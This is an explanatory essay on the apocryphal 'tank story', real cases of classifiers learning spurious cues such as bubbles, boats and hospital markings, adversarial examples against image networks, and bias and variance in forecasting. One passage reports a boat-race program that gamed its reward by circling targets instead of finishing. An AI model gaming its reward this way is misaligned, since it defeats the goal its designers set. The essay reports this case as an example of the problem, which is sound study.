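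In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin claimed to be the source of the tank story. He wrote to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had often retold it, that about half a century earlier he had attended a meeting in Los Angeles where somebody presented a "random net" that could detect tanks in a picture. At the end, Fredkin said that the picture with the tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the picture of the same field without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the network had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one, but he did not claim that anybody had checked.

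Gwern thinks the talk was probably about work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who published a paper on it in 1964. Kanal described the project in a 1991 foreword. At Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963, they built a layered classifier and used it to recognize tanks in aerial photographs. Each unit in the first layer processed a small, overlapping patch of the picture, and two further layers combined the outputs. The researchers set the weights by statistical estimation rather than by the step-by-step training that networks use now. By Kanal's account, the method worked well enough that the Army agency paying for it made the final reports secret, so the team could not publish them. The money then went to a group working on optical methods.

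This classifier may not have been able to use brightness in the way Fredkin suspected. An early report from the project describes passing the pictures through a Laplacian, a filter that compares each point with its neighbours, and notes that this removes absolute brightness. A common form of the filter multiplies a point's brightness by four and subtracts the brightness of the four points around it. If the point has brightness 120 and each neighbour 100, the result is 480 − 400 = 80. If the whole picture is 50 units brighter, the result is 680 − 600, which is still 80.

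This rules out an effect from a uniformly brighter picture, but sunlight could still change the result in other ways. If the light doubles all the values, the filter's result also doubles, to 160. The filter would also pick out the edges of shadows. However, Gwern notes that the photographs seem to have been taken from a low altitude and in similar, possibly controlled, lighting, so there may have been no difference in weather to learn. He also finds the 1964 paper's account of the filter hard to follow, so conclusions based on it are tentative.

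In his reconstruction, Fredkin asks a sensible question that nobody in the room can answer. People repeat it because it is a good point about method, and at some point they start to report it as a finding. The team publishes no rebuttal because its reports are secret and its project is over. People who tell the story as a joke add clouds, shadows, film and generals to explain where the brightness came from and how the researchers found out. Eventually Dreyfus prints one version, and later writers copy it.

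The link to Kanal and Randall is a coherent guess, and the sunshine on the tanks in both Fredkin's email and the Dreyfus version slightly supports it. But Fredkin named neither the speaker nor the project, and he was recalling an event from fifty years before.

### Why it probably never happened, and what would show that it did

The conclusion that the story is false does not depend on that guess. Gwern points out that nobody cites a source. Attempts to trace the story end at a recent book or at Dreyfus, whereas a true story can normally be traced to some obscure report. The versions contradict one another on almost every detail that can vary. The story also has the usual features of an urban legend, because it has a moral, plays on a common distrust, involves a respected institution and reaches most people through a lecture or a friend. Kaufman adds that even the early sources call it a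 legend, and that no participant in such a well-known project ever came forward to correct the record. Fredkin's email is the closest thing to a participant's account, but it reports a question, not a result.

A single dated report could overturn all this if it described a classifier that passed its tests, failed on new tank photographs, and was found to be using the light. The Army's reports on the Philco-Ford project are the obvious place to look. Because the Army kept them secret, the lack of any published failure is weaker evidence against the story than it would be for open research. Gwern replies that other military projects would have left some trace after half a century, in declassified reports or later papers, and that his searches found none. A commenter on Kaufman's post said their doctoral supervisor seemed to know the story more directly, but gave no details.

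In 2015 Kaufman argued that the event, if real, could have happened only five to ten years before 1992. He withdrew the argument two years later, after a reader pointed him to the 1964 paper. The present evidence supports saying that the event probably never happened, which is a stronger claim than saying it is unproven.

### Why today's networks would be unlikely to repeat it

In a passage written around 2017, Gwern also argues that an image network trained in the normal way would be unlikely to make this exact mistake. Engineers standardize the brightness of their pictures before training and add brightened, darkened, cropped or flipped copies. Convolutional networks tend to rely on edges and shapes, and most have already been trained on a large mixed collection of images before being trained on the tank pictures. Engineers can also make a heatmap of the regions that most influenced the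 answer, and they would be suspicious if it did not mark the tank. An army will also want to know where in the picture the tank is, and a network that has learned only the overall brightness cannot locate it.

In one test of this kind, Henderson and Rothe (2017) covered parts of a picture of a tank and showed it to VGG-16, a widely used network. Covering the treads disrupted the network's classification, but covering the sky did not.

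Standardizing brightness gives only limited protection. Suppose the sunny photographs have an average brightness of 160 and the cloudy ones 100. Subtracting each photograph's own average makes both averages 0 and removes the cue. Subtracting the average of the whole collection, 130, leaves them at +30 and −30, as far apart as before. Standardizing also deals only with overall brightness, as does brightening or darkening copies, so a network that looks for shapes can still learn the edges of clouds and shadows. VGG-16 had learned from a huge and varied collection, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how a network trained on one afternoon's photographs would behave.

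### Cases that did happen

The closest real parallel to the tank story is a classifier that machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich developed for 54 classes of insects. The specimens were in vials sorted by class into boxes, and students he hired photographed them in alcohol, one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol in patterns that varied from day to day, so the patterns correlated with class. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a heatmap showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. In an account quoted by Gwern, Dietterich wrote that he was embarrassed to have made "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)".

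He advises photographing specimens in random order, even when one does not know what the danger is. If the students photograph each class on a different day, and the bubbles differ from day to day, a classifier that uses only the bubbles can identify all 54 classes. If they photograph the specimens in random order, each day's bubbles appear with every class, and the same classifier is right about 2% of the time (1 in 54).

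A similar failure occurred in a contest on Kaggle, a data-science competition site, where the task was to sort photographs of fish taken on fishing boats. Gidi Shperber wrote in 2017 that he started with a VGG network already trained on ImageNet. It seemed to solve the problem almost at once but failed on the contest's validation pictures, because it had identified the fish by the boat in the photograph. This is awkward for the argument that earlier training on a broad collection of images keeps a network from relying on such cues.

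Hospital markings on X-rays can be a similar cue. In 2017 Dan Piponi reported from his own work that hospitals specialize in different injuries, and that a network for diagnosing X-rays had used the annotations on the films to identify the hospital they came from. If one hospital sends 90 hip fractures and 10 wrist fractures and another sends the reverse, a program that reads only the hospital's markings can classify 180 of the 200 X-rays correctly. Gwern quotes no figures from Piponi or Dietterich, so these are first-hand reports rather than measurements.

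Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) compared a deep convolutional network with an older classifier on a standard collection of photographs. The older system used image features designed by people and a simpler statistical procedure to separate the classes. It recognized horses by a copyright mark on the pictures, while Gwern reports that the deep network used the correct parts of the image. However, the deep network may have recognized aeroplanes by the sky behind them. The older system relied on the copyright mark even though people had built more of their own knowledge of images into it, and the comparison does not support the idea that simpler statistics are safer.

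After the tank story, the example people repeat most often is a network that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It does not belong among the accidental cases, because Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) wrote that they had trained the classifier badly on purpose. They wanted to find out whether people could spot the fault with the help of LIME, their method for showing which parts of a picture decided an answer. After seeing the explanations, almost all the participants identified the snow, and their trust in the classifier dropped. By 2017 at least one popular article was presenting the experiment as an accidental blunder, although anyone can look up the original paper, which is not possible with the tank story.

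Backgrounds still cause errors in much newer systems. In 2025, Vo and colleagues tested vision language models trained on far more varied pictures than an army photographer could supply. The models still counted more accurately when the background was removed.

### Cues that are only sometimes false

It is sometimes hard to decide whether a cue is a shortcut. Doctors sometimes mark a suspicious mole with a purple pen. Winkler and colleagues (2019) gave a commercial skin-cancer classifier photographs of the same growths before and after marking, and the marks made it more likely to call them malignant. In another skin-cancer study, according to press coverage, the network was more likely to call a growth malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because dermatologists measure the growths that worry them.

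Gwern doubts that these count as failures. The ink and the ruler show that a doctor was concerned, and a classifier that uses this information may do better in the clinic. He would want a trial in several hospitals that followed patients until it was clear who had cancer. His argument is reasonable as long as doctors take the photographs. A patient who photographs a mole at home will probably not lay a ruler beside it, and a program that treats a missing ruler as a sign that the mole is benign will then be wrong for no medical reason. Studying the classifier alone therefore can't show whether such a cue is harmless, because that depends on who uses it.

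Wu and Zhang (2016) reported that a network could tell from identity photographs whether a person had a criminal record. After heavy criticism, they explained that the pictures of criminals were government identity portraits, while most of the others were website portraits from law firms, estate agents and other organizations. A network could do well on this collection by distinguishing government photographs from company ones. Gwern knows of no direct replication and is highly sceptical, and there is little reason to accept the result until somebody repeats the test with pictures from a single source.

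The same problem occurs without photographs or neural networks. Thompson (1996) used an evolutionary method, which keeps the best of many random variations and varies them again, to design a circuit on a chip that could tell a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz one. The circuit worked perfectly only at temperatures within the range of about 10°C that occurred in the room during the two weeks of evolution, and it got worse when he moved it to another part of the chip. It even depended on parts that were not connected to the rest. In a similar experiment by Bird and Layzell (2002), a circuit meant to generate its own oscillating signal instead picked up radio signals from the laboratory's computers.

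Animals also learn incidental cues, as a true story about tanks shows. In the Second World War, the Soviet army trained dogs to attack enemy tanks but used its own tanks for practice. The dogs then sought out Soviet tanks because they recognized the smell of the fuel or the canisters, and the two sides used different fuels. Gwern lists this as one of several reasons why the programme failed. Hayles repeats a story about people that may be no truer than the tank legend. In it, American soldiers train on simulators that show flames when they destroy a tank. In the Gulf War, they then fire four or five times as much ammunition as they need at some Iraqi tanks because no flames appear.

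### How common the problem is

Gwern accepts that such cases occur but thinks the tank story exaggerates the danger. He argues that if biased datasets often made classifiers useless in practice, people would have plenty of real examples and would not need a fifty-year-old fiction. He adds that ordinary tests caught most of the real cases.

The best figures Gwern cites come from Torralba and Efros (2011). They trained a classifier to guess which of several well-known collections a photograph belonged to, and it guessed better than chance, so each collection had its own recognizable look. They then trained classifiers on one collection and tested them on another. A car classifier trained on ImageNet scored 57% there and 36% on the cars of another collection, PASCAL. The score did not fall close to zero in any pairing. Gwern calls the glass perhaps half full, because the classifiers had learned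 something about cars that carried over. But a classifier that loses 21 of its 57 points between two sets of ordinary car photographs has also learned a good deal about the set it was trained on. These classifiers were simpler than today's networks, and their scores describe the technology of 2011.

The argument from the shortage of examples is weaker, because the known cases are only those that somebody noticed and was willing to admit. Dietterich's classifier looked like a success, and he discovered the problem from a heatmap. Someone content with the score might have published the result. The known cases prove that the problem occurs, but they don't show how often.

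Gwern also expects the problem to limit itself, because the errors a classifier makes in use supply counter-examples for its next round of training. This works for a program that sorts cucumbers, where somebody soon notices the mistakes. It works slowly for a skin-cancer program, where the correct diagnosis may take years to emerge, and not at all if nobody checks the answers. He worries more about systems that pursue the wrong goal. In a boat race, for example, a program rewarded for hitting targets circled to hit them repeatedly and never finished, a fault that representative data would not have fixed.

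He would therefore stop telling the tank story. It makes a real problem look like a myth, and it suggests that machines fail in amusing ways that any sensible person can diagnose by comparing the photographs. That is misleading, as he says, because a classifier that relies on rulers or hospital markings is right most of the time, whereas the one in the legend fails completely and somebody soon explains why.

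### Bad data or a bad way of learning

The tank legend combines two of Gigerenzer's beliefs. The first is that networks find associations without knowing what a picture shows, and the documented cases support it. The second is that complex algorithms fail when the world changes, but the insect case is not an example of this. The insects looked the same throughout the project and the list of 54 classes was fixed, so their world was stable in the ordinary sense, yet the classifier still learned to rely on the bubbles.

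Gigerenzer could answer that a world counts as stable only if future cases resemble the training data, and that insects without those bubbles did not. But by that definition, engineers can make a world stable by collecting better pictures, as his opponents say. His principle would then apply only to changes that nobody could have photographed in advance, which excludes the cases of bubbles, boats and copyright marks.

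The documented cases also don't show that statistical learning must fail. Two systems learned to recognize horses from the same image collection, and only one relied on the copyright mark. But flaws in the data are easier to see afterwards than beforehand. Dietterich was an expert who knew the tank story, and his students still photographed the sorted specimens one box at a time, as anyone would.

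Repairs for known shortcuts require somebody to know the shortcut first. Dietterich's remedy, photographing the vials in random order, partly avoids this problem. It breaks the link between bubbles and insects, along with any other link created by the day a picture was taken, even if nobody has noticed it. But every specimen still lies in alcohol in one laboratory, so an insect on a leaf remains a new case. Dietterich could have shuffled his vials because he controlled how the pictures were made, but nobody can assign injuries to hospitals at random. Engineers who work with hospital pictures have to record where each one came from and test the classifier on hospitals that supplied none of the training pictures.

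## Do machines recognise a school bus as people do?

The tank story is probably a legend, but Gigerenzer's other example comes from a real experiment. He told Fractal that a deep network can classify a picture of nothing but horizontal yellow stripes as a school bus. He named no study there, but his description fits an experiment in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014).

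People often confuse this experiment with two other well-known ones. In one, researchers altered a photograph of a school bus too slightly for anyone to notice, and the network's answer changed to "ostrich". In the other, researchers turned a computer model of a bus to unusual angles, and the network stopped recognizing it. The three errors arise in different ways, so they bear differently on Gigerenzer's claim that machines don't see as people do.

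### The bus and the ostrich

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from photographs that a network already classified correctly. The network was AlexNet, a convolutional network that had learned from ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs. Ordinary training keeps the photographs fixed and adjusts the network's parameters. The researchers kept the parameters fixed and adjusted the photograph:

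1. They chose a wrong label, "ostrich".
2. They wrote x for the photograph and r for the list of changes to its pixels, and searched for the r that makes c · |r| + l(f(x + r), ostrich) as small as possible. The first term is the size of the change, multiplied by a number c. The second is the penalty the network would receive if "ostrich" were the correct answer.
3. They kept every pixel within the range that an image can have.
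4. They tried different values of c until they had a small change that made the network answer "ostrich".

They succeeded with every picture they tried on every network they studied. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the AlexNet changes averaged 0.0065 per pixel, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

Random changes to a picture do far less harm than deliberate ones. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still got 51% right. Deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large brought its accuracy to zero. Pictures that fool a network therefore seem to be very rare among those close to a given photograph, and a street camera is unlikely to produce one by accident.

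The altered bus is still a bus, so this is a covariate shift. Because someone made the change on purpose, it is also an adversarial example in the strictest sense.

### The stripes

Nguyen and colleagues generated pictures using a process modelled on evolution instead of starting from a photograph. They had hoped the results would be recognisable.

1. A small formula generates each picture. It takes the position of a pixel and returns a colour. The formulas can contain sine functions, which repeat at regular intervals, so stripes arise easily.
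2. The program keeps the best picture so far for each of ImageNet's 1,000 labels.
3. It picks one of these pictures, changes its formula at random and gives the new picture to AlexNet, which assigns a percentage to every label.
4. If the new picture gets a higher percentage for some label than that label's current best, it takes its place.

After 5,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 labels was 88.11%, about as high as for real photographs. Confidence averaged 99.12% in a selection of pictures chosen to show their variety. When the program changed pixels one at a time instead of using formulas, the median reached only 21.59% after 20,000 generations.

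The percentages make the result look stranger than it is, because they must add up to 100 across the 1,000 labels, and none of those labels is "striped pattern" or "none of these". The process also rewarded only features that set one label apart from the rest. Yellow with dark stripes distinguishes school buses from nearly everything else on the list, so the program gained little by adding wheels or windows. When the researchers removed some of the repeated elements from their pictures, the confidence often fell slightly. A network that had learned the overall structure of an object should not become more confident when a part appears too many times.

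The stripes are not a case of covariate shift, because that requires a correct label that stays the same, and no label on the list is correct for them. The network estimates only P(y | x), not P(x), the probability of meeting such a picture. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a model that estimated both could have lower confidence in its label for the striped picture because such a picture is improbable. They could not test this, because models of that kind did not yet work well on large photographs.

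A second network with the same design and training data, but different random starting weights, gave the same label to about 64% of the evolved pictures. Much of what the program exploited was therefore typical of the ImageNet photographs, and the rest was specific to the first network.

### The overturned bus

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, left the pixels alone and moved the object. They worked as follows:

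1. They bought detailed 3D computer models of 30 objects, most of them vehicles, which included a school bus.
2. They checked that Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier from Google, recognized the models. From 36 ordinary viewpoints per object, it was right 83% of the time, slightly more often than on ImageNet's own photographs.
3. They placed each object at a random position in the camera's view, turned it at random about all three axes, and rendered the result against a plain background.
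4. They did this a million times per object in each of three kinds of lighting, and counted the correct answers.

Inception-v3 recognized the school bus in 3.48% of the three million pictures. Rates for all the objects ranged from 0.29% for a jeep to 49.88% for an umbrella, with a median of 3.09%. Alcorn and colleagues also tested YOLOv3, which locates objects as well as naming them and was trained on a different set of pictures. It found the bus in all 36 ordinary views, but in only four of 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had confidently misclassified.

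Alcorn and colleagues also started from random poses that Inception-v3 got right and changed one angle at a time. Typically, tipping the object 8° forwards or backwards, rolling it 9° sideways or turning it 10° was enough to cause an error. But these starting poses were often isolated successes, so an 8° tilt wouldn't necessarily make a bus seen squarely from the front unrecognizable.

The random poses behind the 3.48% include buses that are upside down, far away or partly out of the frame, and Alcorn and colleagues did not measure how many of these poses people would recognize. They call naming an object from an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task. Still, buses do overturn, and the researchers found real photographs of strangely placed objects that the network also misclassified.

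This is a covariate shift, and it can happen without an attacker. The researchers compared a sample of the failed poses with ImageNet's roughly 1,300 school bus photographs and found nothing similar. Footballs, which look much the same from every side, caused errors only 4% to 5% of the time, though their distinctive pattern may also have made them easier to recognise.

| Experiment | Picture | Network's answer | Result | Kind of shift |
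|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues | Photograph with invisible changes | Ostrich | Worked on every picture tried | Covariate shift made on purpose |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Evolved stripes | School bus | Median confidence 88% over all labels | No correct label exists |
| Alcorn and colleagues | Rendered bus in random poses | Many wrong labels | Wrong in 96.5% of pictures | Covariate shift without an attacker |

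As with Dietterich's insects, the objects stayed the same in all three experiments, so none of the experiments shows an algorithm failing because the world changed. Gigerenzer uses the stripes to support another claim, that networks and people recognize things differently, which needs its own evidence.

### Why tiny changes are enough

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the ostrich result with a short calculation. Suppose a classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Changing input i by η_i changes the score by w_i · η_i. Somebody who may change each input by at most ε does the most damage by moving every input up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. All the small effects then point the same way. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score moves by

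ε · m · n.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, which makes 150,528 inputs. If ε is 0.007 and the average weight is 0.01, the score moves by 0.007 · 0.01 · 150,528, or about 10.5. If the classifier converts a score s into the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), a picture with a score of −5 has a 0.7% probability of belonging to the label. The change raises its score to 5.5 and its probability to 99.6%.

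If the direction of each change is random, the effects mostly cancel out. With weights of equal size, the typical movement is ε · m · √n, or about 0.03. This is nearly 400 times smaller, which is why random noise is so much less harmful.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a deep network behaves much like a simple sum, though it is not one. They computed how the penalty for a wrong answer changes with each pixel, then shifted every pixel by ε in the direction that raises it. With ε at 0.007, roughly the smallest step an image file can record, this single change made a leading network of the time label a panda as a gibbon.

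Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. After changes of 0.25 per pixel, its error rate rose to 99%, which doesn't support the idea that complexity causes these errors. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a deep network can at least represent a rule that resists such changes, whereas a simple linear model can't.

But the formula favours rules that are simple in the sense of using few inputs, as Gigerenzer's do. A heuristic that uses two cues has n = 2, so tiny changes in them add up to very little. A large change in one cue, such as a cloudy sky, can still reverse the answer.

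Later measurements showed that the linear account is incomplete. Many deep networks consist of a great many linear pieces, each covering a small region of possible pictures, and the account assumes that a photograph and its altered version lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie on different pieces, with more bends between them than in a random direction. The sum still explains how thousands of small effects can accumulate.

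### Patterns that are real but fragile

The linear account explains how small changes can move a score, but not what the network's weights respond to. The weights might reflect accidents of training, or they might respond to something in the pictures that actually predicts the label.

A hypothetical example shows how a pattern can be informative but fragile. Each picture has 10,000 pixels, and every pixel is 0.002 brighter than average if the picture shows a bus and 0.002 darker if it doesn't. Random variation in each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.1, fifty times as large, so nobody could see the difference. Averaging all the pixels reduces the random variation to 0.001, and the average then gives the right answer 97.7% of the time. If an attacker darkens every pixel of the bus pictures by 0.004, about one brightness step, and brightens the other pictures by the same amount, the same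 rule is right only 2.3% of the time.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that photographs are full of patterns that people can't see but that help predict the label. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the label. A useful feature is robust if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst change allowed to the image, and non-robust otherwise. Ordinary training selects features only for usefulness, so it doesn't favour a visible tail or ear over an invisible pattern that predicts the label equally well.

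They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object:

1. They took each training photograph, say of a dog, and chose another label at random, say "cat".
2. They changed the photograph imperceptibly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat.
3. They put it in a new training set with the label "cat". To a person, this set looks mislabelled throughout.
4. They trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

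The new network got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% for one trained on the original photographs and 10% for guessing. In a harsher version, every dog received the same wrong label, every cat received another, and so on. A network that went by visible shapes would be wrong almost every time, but the network trained this way got 43.7% right. It must have learned real features of cats from changes that people cannot see.

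Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the photographs so that they mainly kept features used by a network trained to resist attacks. A network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way resisted attacks well, so the weakness depends on the data as well as the training method.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that others have built adversarial examples that don't use informative patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile patterns are as useful as ordinary visible features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of the patterns are small parts of features people also use, such as a cat's whiskers, and that attackers can easily exploit these parts.

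The experiment supports part of Gigerenzer's view, because the network uses associations between pixels that no person would use. But these associations are not mistakes unless someone tampers with the pictures. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) notes that networks trained without the associations classify natural images less accurately, and asks whether people would use them too if they could see them.

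### Can people guess the machine's answer?

If networks recognized objects in a wholly alien way, people should be unable to predict their strangest mistakes. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this in eight experiments with some 1,800 participants. In the first, each person saw 48 of the pictures that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved, each with two labels, the network's own and one taken at random from the other pictures. Participants correctly guessed which label the network had chosen 74% of the time.

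Zhou and Firestone made the task harder in later experiments, for example by offering all 48 labels at once or by simply asking "What is this?". They mostly reported the share of participants who did better than chance, which was high. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and calculated how often people agreed with the network on average.

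| Task | Participants better than chance | Average agreement | Agreement by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved pictures, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Evolved pictures, network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Evolved pictures, guess the network's label from 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Evolved pictures, "What is this?", 48 labels | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Pictures like television static, eight choices | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
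| Altered handwritten digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a small patch of noise | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| 3D objects with a misleading texture | 83% | 60% | 50% |

Both columns are correct, but they measure different things. With 48 labels to choose from, a person who agreed with the network on only 2 of the 48 pictures counted as better than chance. None of the 335 people who had 48 labels agreed with the network on as many as half of the pictures.

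In new experiments, Dujmović and colleagues used an evolved picture of a glowing orange curve, which the network classifies as a volcano with near certainty. They offered people the labels "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all objects that can look like a glowing orange curve. Over ten pictures with such rival labels, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, and guessing would give 25%. Agreement was 49.8% when the rival labels were drawn at random from the other pictures. It could fall below chance when people saw a less recognizable picture evolved for the same label.

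These results fit Zhou and Firestone's distinction between looking like a dog, as a cloud can, and appearing to be one. People can express that distinction, whereas the network in these experiments could only pick the best label on its list. A person who had to choose one of the 1,000 labels for yellow and black stripes might well choose "school bus" too. But few people would be 99% sure that they were looking at one, and Dujmović and colleagues found that people treat such features as compatible with several objects. Gigerenzer is right that the network's judgement differs from a person's, but the cue it uses is not always strange.

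Comparing people with machines is harder when the changes to a picture are invisible. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anybody could find the gibbon in the altered panda, but they attribute this partly to the limits of the eye rather than to how people recognise objects. Many of these changes are too small to alter a pixel on a screen. They add that slightly rotating or rescaling the picture usually restores the network's correct answer, so such pictures are less of a threat to a car with a camera than visible patterns are.

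### How many buses does a child need?

Gigerenzer compares a child who has seen one or a few school buses with a network that needs thousands of pictures. ImageNet has about 1,300 photographs of school buses, so his figure is roughly right for a classifier trained only on ImageNet. But the child already has some knowledge to draw on when she sees her first school bus.

A four-year-old who has been awake for twelve hours a day has had her eyes open for about 63 million seconds. Eyes settle on a new point about three times a second, which gives some 190 million glimpses, well over a hundred times the number of pictures in ImageNet. Most of these glimpses are of the same rooms and people, so it might be fairer to count one picture a minute, which gives about a million, slightly fewer than ImageNet has. Her experience is therefore comparable in size to a large training set, though she had few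 captions and could walk around the objects.

By the time a child sees her first school bus, she already knows about wheels, windows, cars and things that look different from behind, so the fair comparison is with a network that has also learned from other pictures first. Kirichenko and colleagues, for instance, repaired a bird classifier of this kind with only a small set of new examples. CLIP needs no labelled buses, although its training pictures surely included some buses.

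*The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2022) compared children of several ages with adults and with networks on distorted pictures. Young children were already about as robust as adults, which suggests that people don't need a lifetime of looking to cope with distortion. Networks had made large gains on such pictures mainly because their training sets kept growing. So Gigerenzer is probably right that people learn to see robustly from less material, but "one or a few" is only the number of buses and leaves out everything the child saw before them.

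### Newer models

All three experiments used networks that are now long out of date, and the three errors have not aged in the same way.

The best evidence of progress is on unusual angles. CLIP lost far less accuracy than an ordinary network on ObjectNet, which shows objects in odd poses and against odd backgrounds. But ObjectNet's pictures are much easier than a bus turned at random in three dimensions, so this doesn't show that CLIP would pass Alcorn and colleagues' test. A driver also has to do more than recognise a bus, and robotaxis have driven past school buses that had stopped for children.

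The yellow stripes fooled classifiers that had to choose from a fixed list of labels. A vision language model answers in words and can describe the picture as a pattern of yellow stripes, so it should be harder to fool this way. But the early 2025 models that miscounted stripes and legs in tests by Vo and colleagues still judged pictures by a few typical features, though newer models may do better.

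Researchers are still studying invisible changes to images, more than a decade after a network labelled a school bus an ostrich. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) treats them, as its title suggests, as a general weakness of this type of network. The paper is good evidence about convolutional networks but weaker evidence about the large models behind chatbots, because many of those have a different design.

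### Do defences hold?

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which engineers add attacked pictures with their correct labels to the training set. It often works well against the attack it was built for. Goodfellow and colleagues reduced a digit classifier's errors on attacked pictures from 89.4% to 17.9%, but when the improved classifier was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%. Adding random noise to the training pictures hardly helped, as expected from the calculation about random changes.

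Nguyen and colleagues gave their networks an extra label for fooling pictures and retrained them. On handwritten digits this failed. Even after 15 rounds, when fooling pictures made up a quarter of the training set, the evolutionary algorithm still produced new ones that the network labelled with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, a single round cut the median confidence in fooling pictures from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures from the same kind of formula under the new label. It had learned, in part, to detect pictures made by a formula, whether or not they showed something it knew.

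Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet on strange poses of their 30 objects. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, but on seven new objects of the same kinds, such as a different model of the same type of vehicle, it fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. The researchers suspect the network may have used the plain grey background to tell the rendered pictures from ImageNet's photographs, a shortcut that the retraining would have created. They think many more 3D models might help, but no public collection was large enough to test this.

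## Do simple rules predict better when conditions change?

Dietterich's insects and the overturned buses were the same objects before and after, so they are poor evidence for Gigerenzer's claim that complex algorithms fail when the world changes. Forecasting is a better test, because forecasters always apply a model to a period outside its data. Gigerenzer's favourite example is flu forecasting, where a rule that uses a single number beat a program Google had built from millions of searches. The rule won by less than he usually reports, and later tests suggest that such an advantage holds only for forecasts a week or two ahead.

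### How ignoring data can reduce error

Psychologists long assumed that heuristics save effort at the cost of accuracy. Neth and Gigerenzer (2015), in *Heuristics*, reply that under uncertainty a strategy that ignores information can be both faster and more accurate. The usual explanation is the bias–variance decomposition, which Gigerenzer gives in his lecture slides as

total error = (bias)² + variance + noise.

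Error here means the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. Imagine a forecaster who draws many training samples from one population and fits the same kind of model to each. Her prediction f differs from sample to sample and averages f̄. The outcome is μ + e, where μ is the true average and e is chance. Each error then splits into three parts:

f − (μ + e) = (f − f̄) + (f̄ − μ) − e.

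When she squares this and averages it, the mixed products vanish, because f − f̄ and e both average zero and are unrelated to each other. This leaves the average of (f − f̄)², which is the variance, plus (f̄ − μ)², which is the squared bias, plus the average of e², which is the noise. *Why we need biased AI* (Fabi and Hagendorff, 2022) gives the example of a model that assumes a straight line where the true relation is curved. This model is biased because it is wrong in the same way on every sample. A model with high variance is wrong in a different way on each sample, because it fits the chance variation in that sample.

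Suppose a company has four weeks of sales records for its ten shops and wants to forecast each shop's sales next week. Five shops truly average 2 sales a week above the mean of all ten, and the other five average 2 below it. Weekly sales fluctuate by chance with a standard deviation of 6, so the noise variance is 36.

| Forecast for each shop | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
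| The shop's own average | 0 | 36/4 = 9 | 36 | 45 |
| The average of all ten shops | 4 | 36/40 = 0.9 | 36 | 40.9 |

The second forecast is better even though it ignores which shop the sales came from. Its advantage lasts only while the records are short. From the ninth week on, each shop's own average predicts better because its variance has fallen to 4. Markowitz's equal split of his savings follows the same logic, since he accepted some bias in return for having nothing to estimate.

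Bias and variance do not always trade off in this simple way. Ben Taieb and Taylor, in *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, point out that very large neural networks can fit their training data exactly and still predict new cases well, sometimes better than smaller networks. Researchers call this double descent, because the error on new cases falls, rises and then falls again as the model grows. A model with many parameters therefore does not necessarily have high variance. Ben Taieb and Taylor knew of no studies on how this affects forecasting.

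The decomposition assumes that μ is the same in the training sample and in the future, so it describes out-of-sample error and leaves out the changes in conditions that Gigerenzer cares about most. If a new supermarket takes ten sales a week from every shop, both totals rise by 100, to 145 and 140.9. The simple forecast keeps its lead of 4.1 but gains no protection from the change. Gigerenzer's slides put the words "Out-of-Population Prediction" beside the formula, but low variance alone does not help a rule predict in a changed population, so something else has to explain why a simple rule would adapt.

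### Google Flu Trends

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimate each week what share of doctor visits are for flu-like illness, and publish the figure on the Friday of the following week. Google's engineers hoped to estimate it sooner from people's searches. According to Gigerenzer, they analysed some 50 million search terms and tried 450 million algorithms. Their final model was a weighted sum of 45 variables. They trained it on data from 2003 to 2007 and tested it on 2007 to 2008, where its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures.

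Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) note in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* that correlation is a weak test of a forecast. Predictions of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15, although each is 10 too low.

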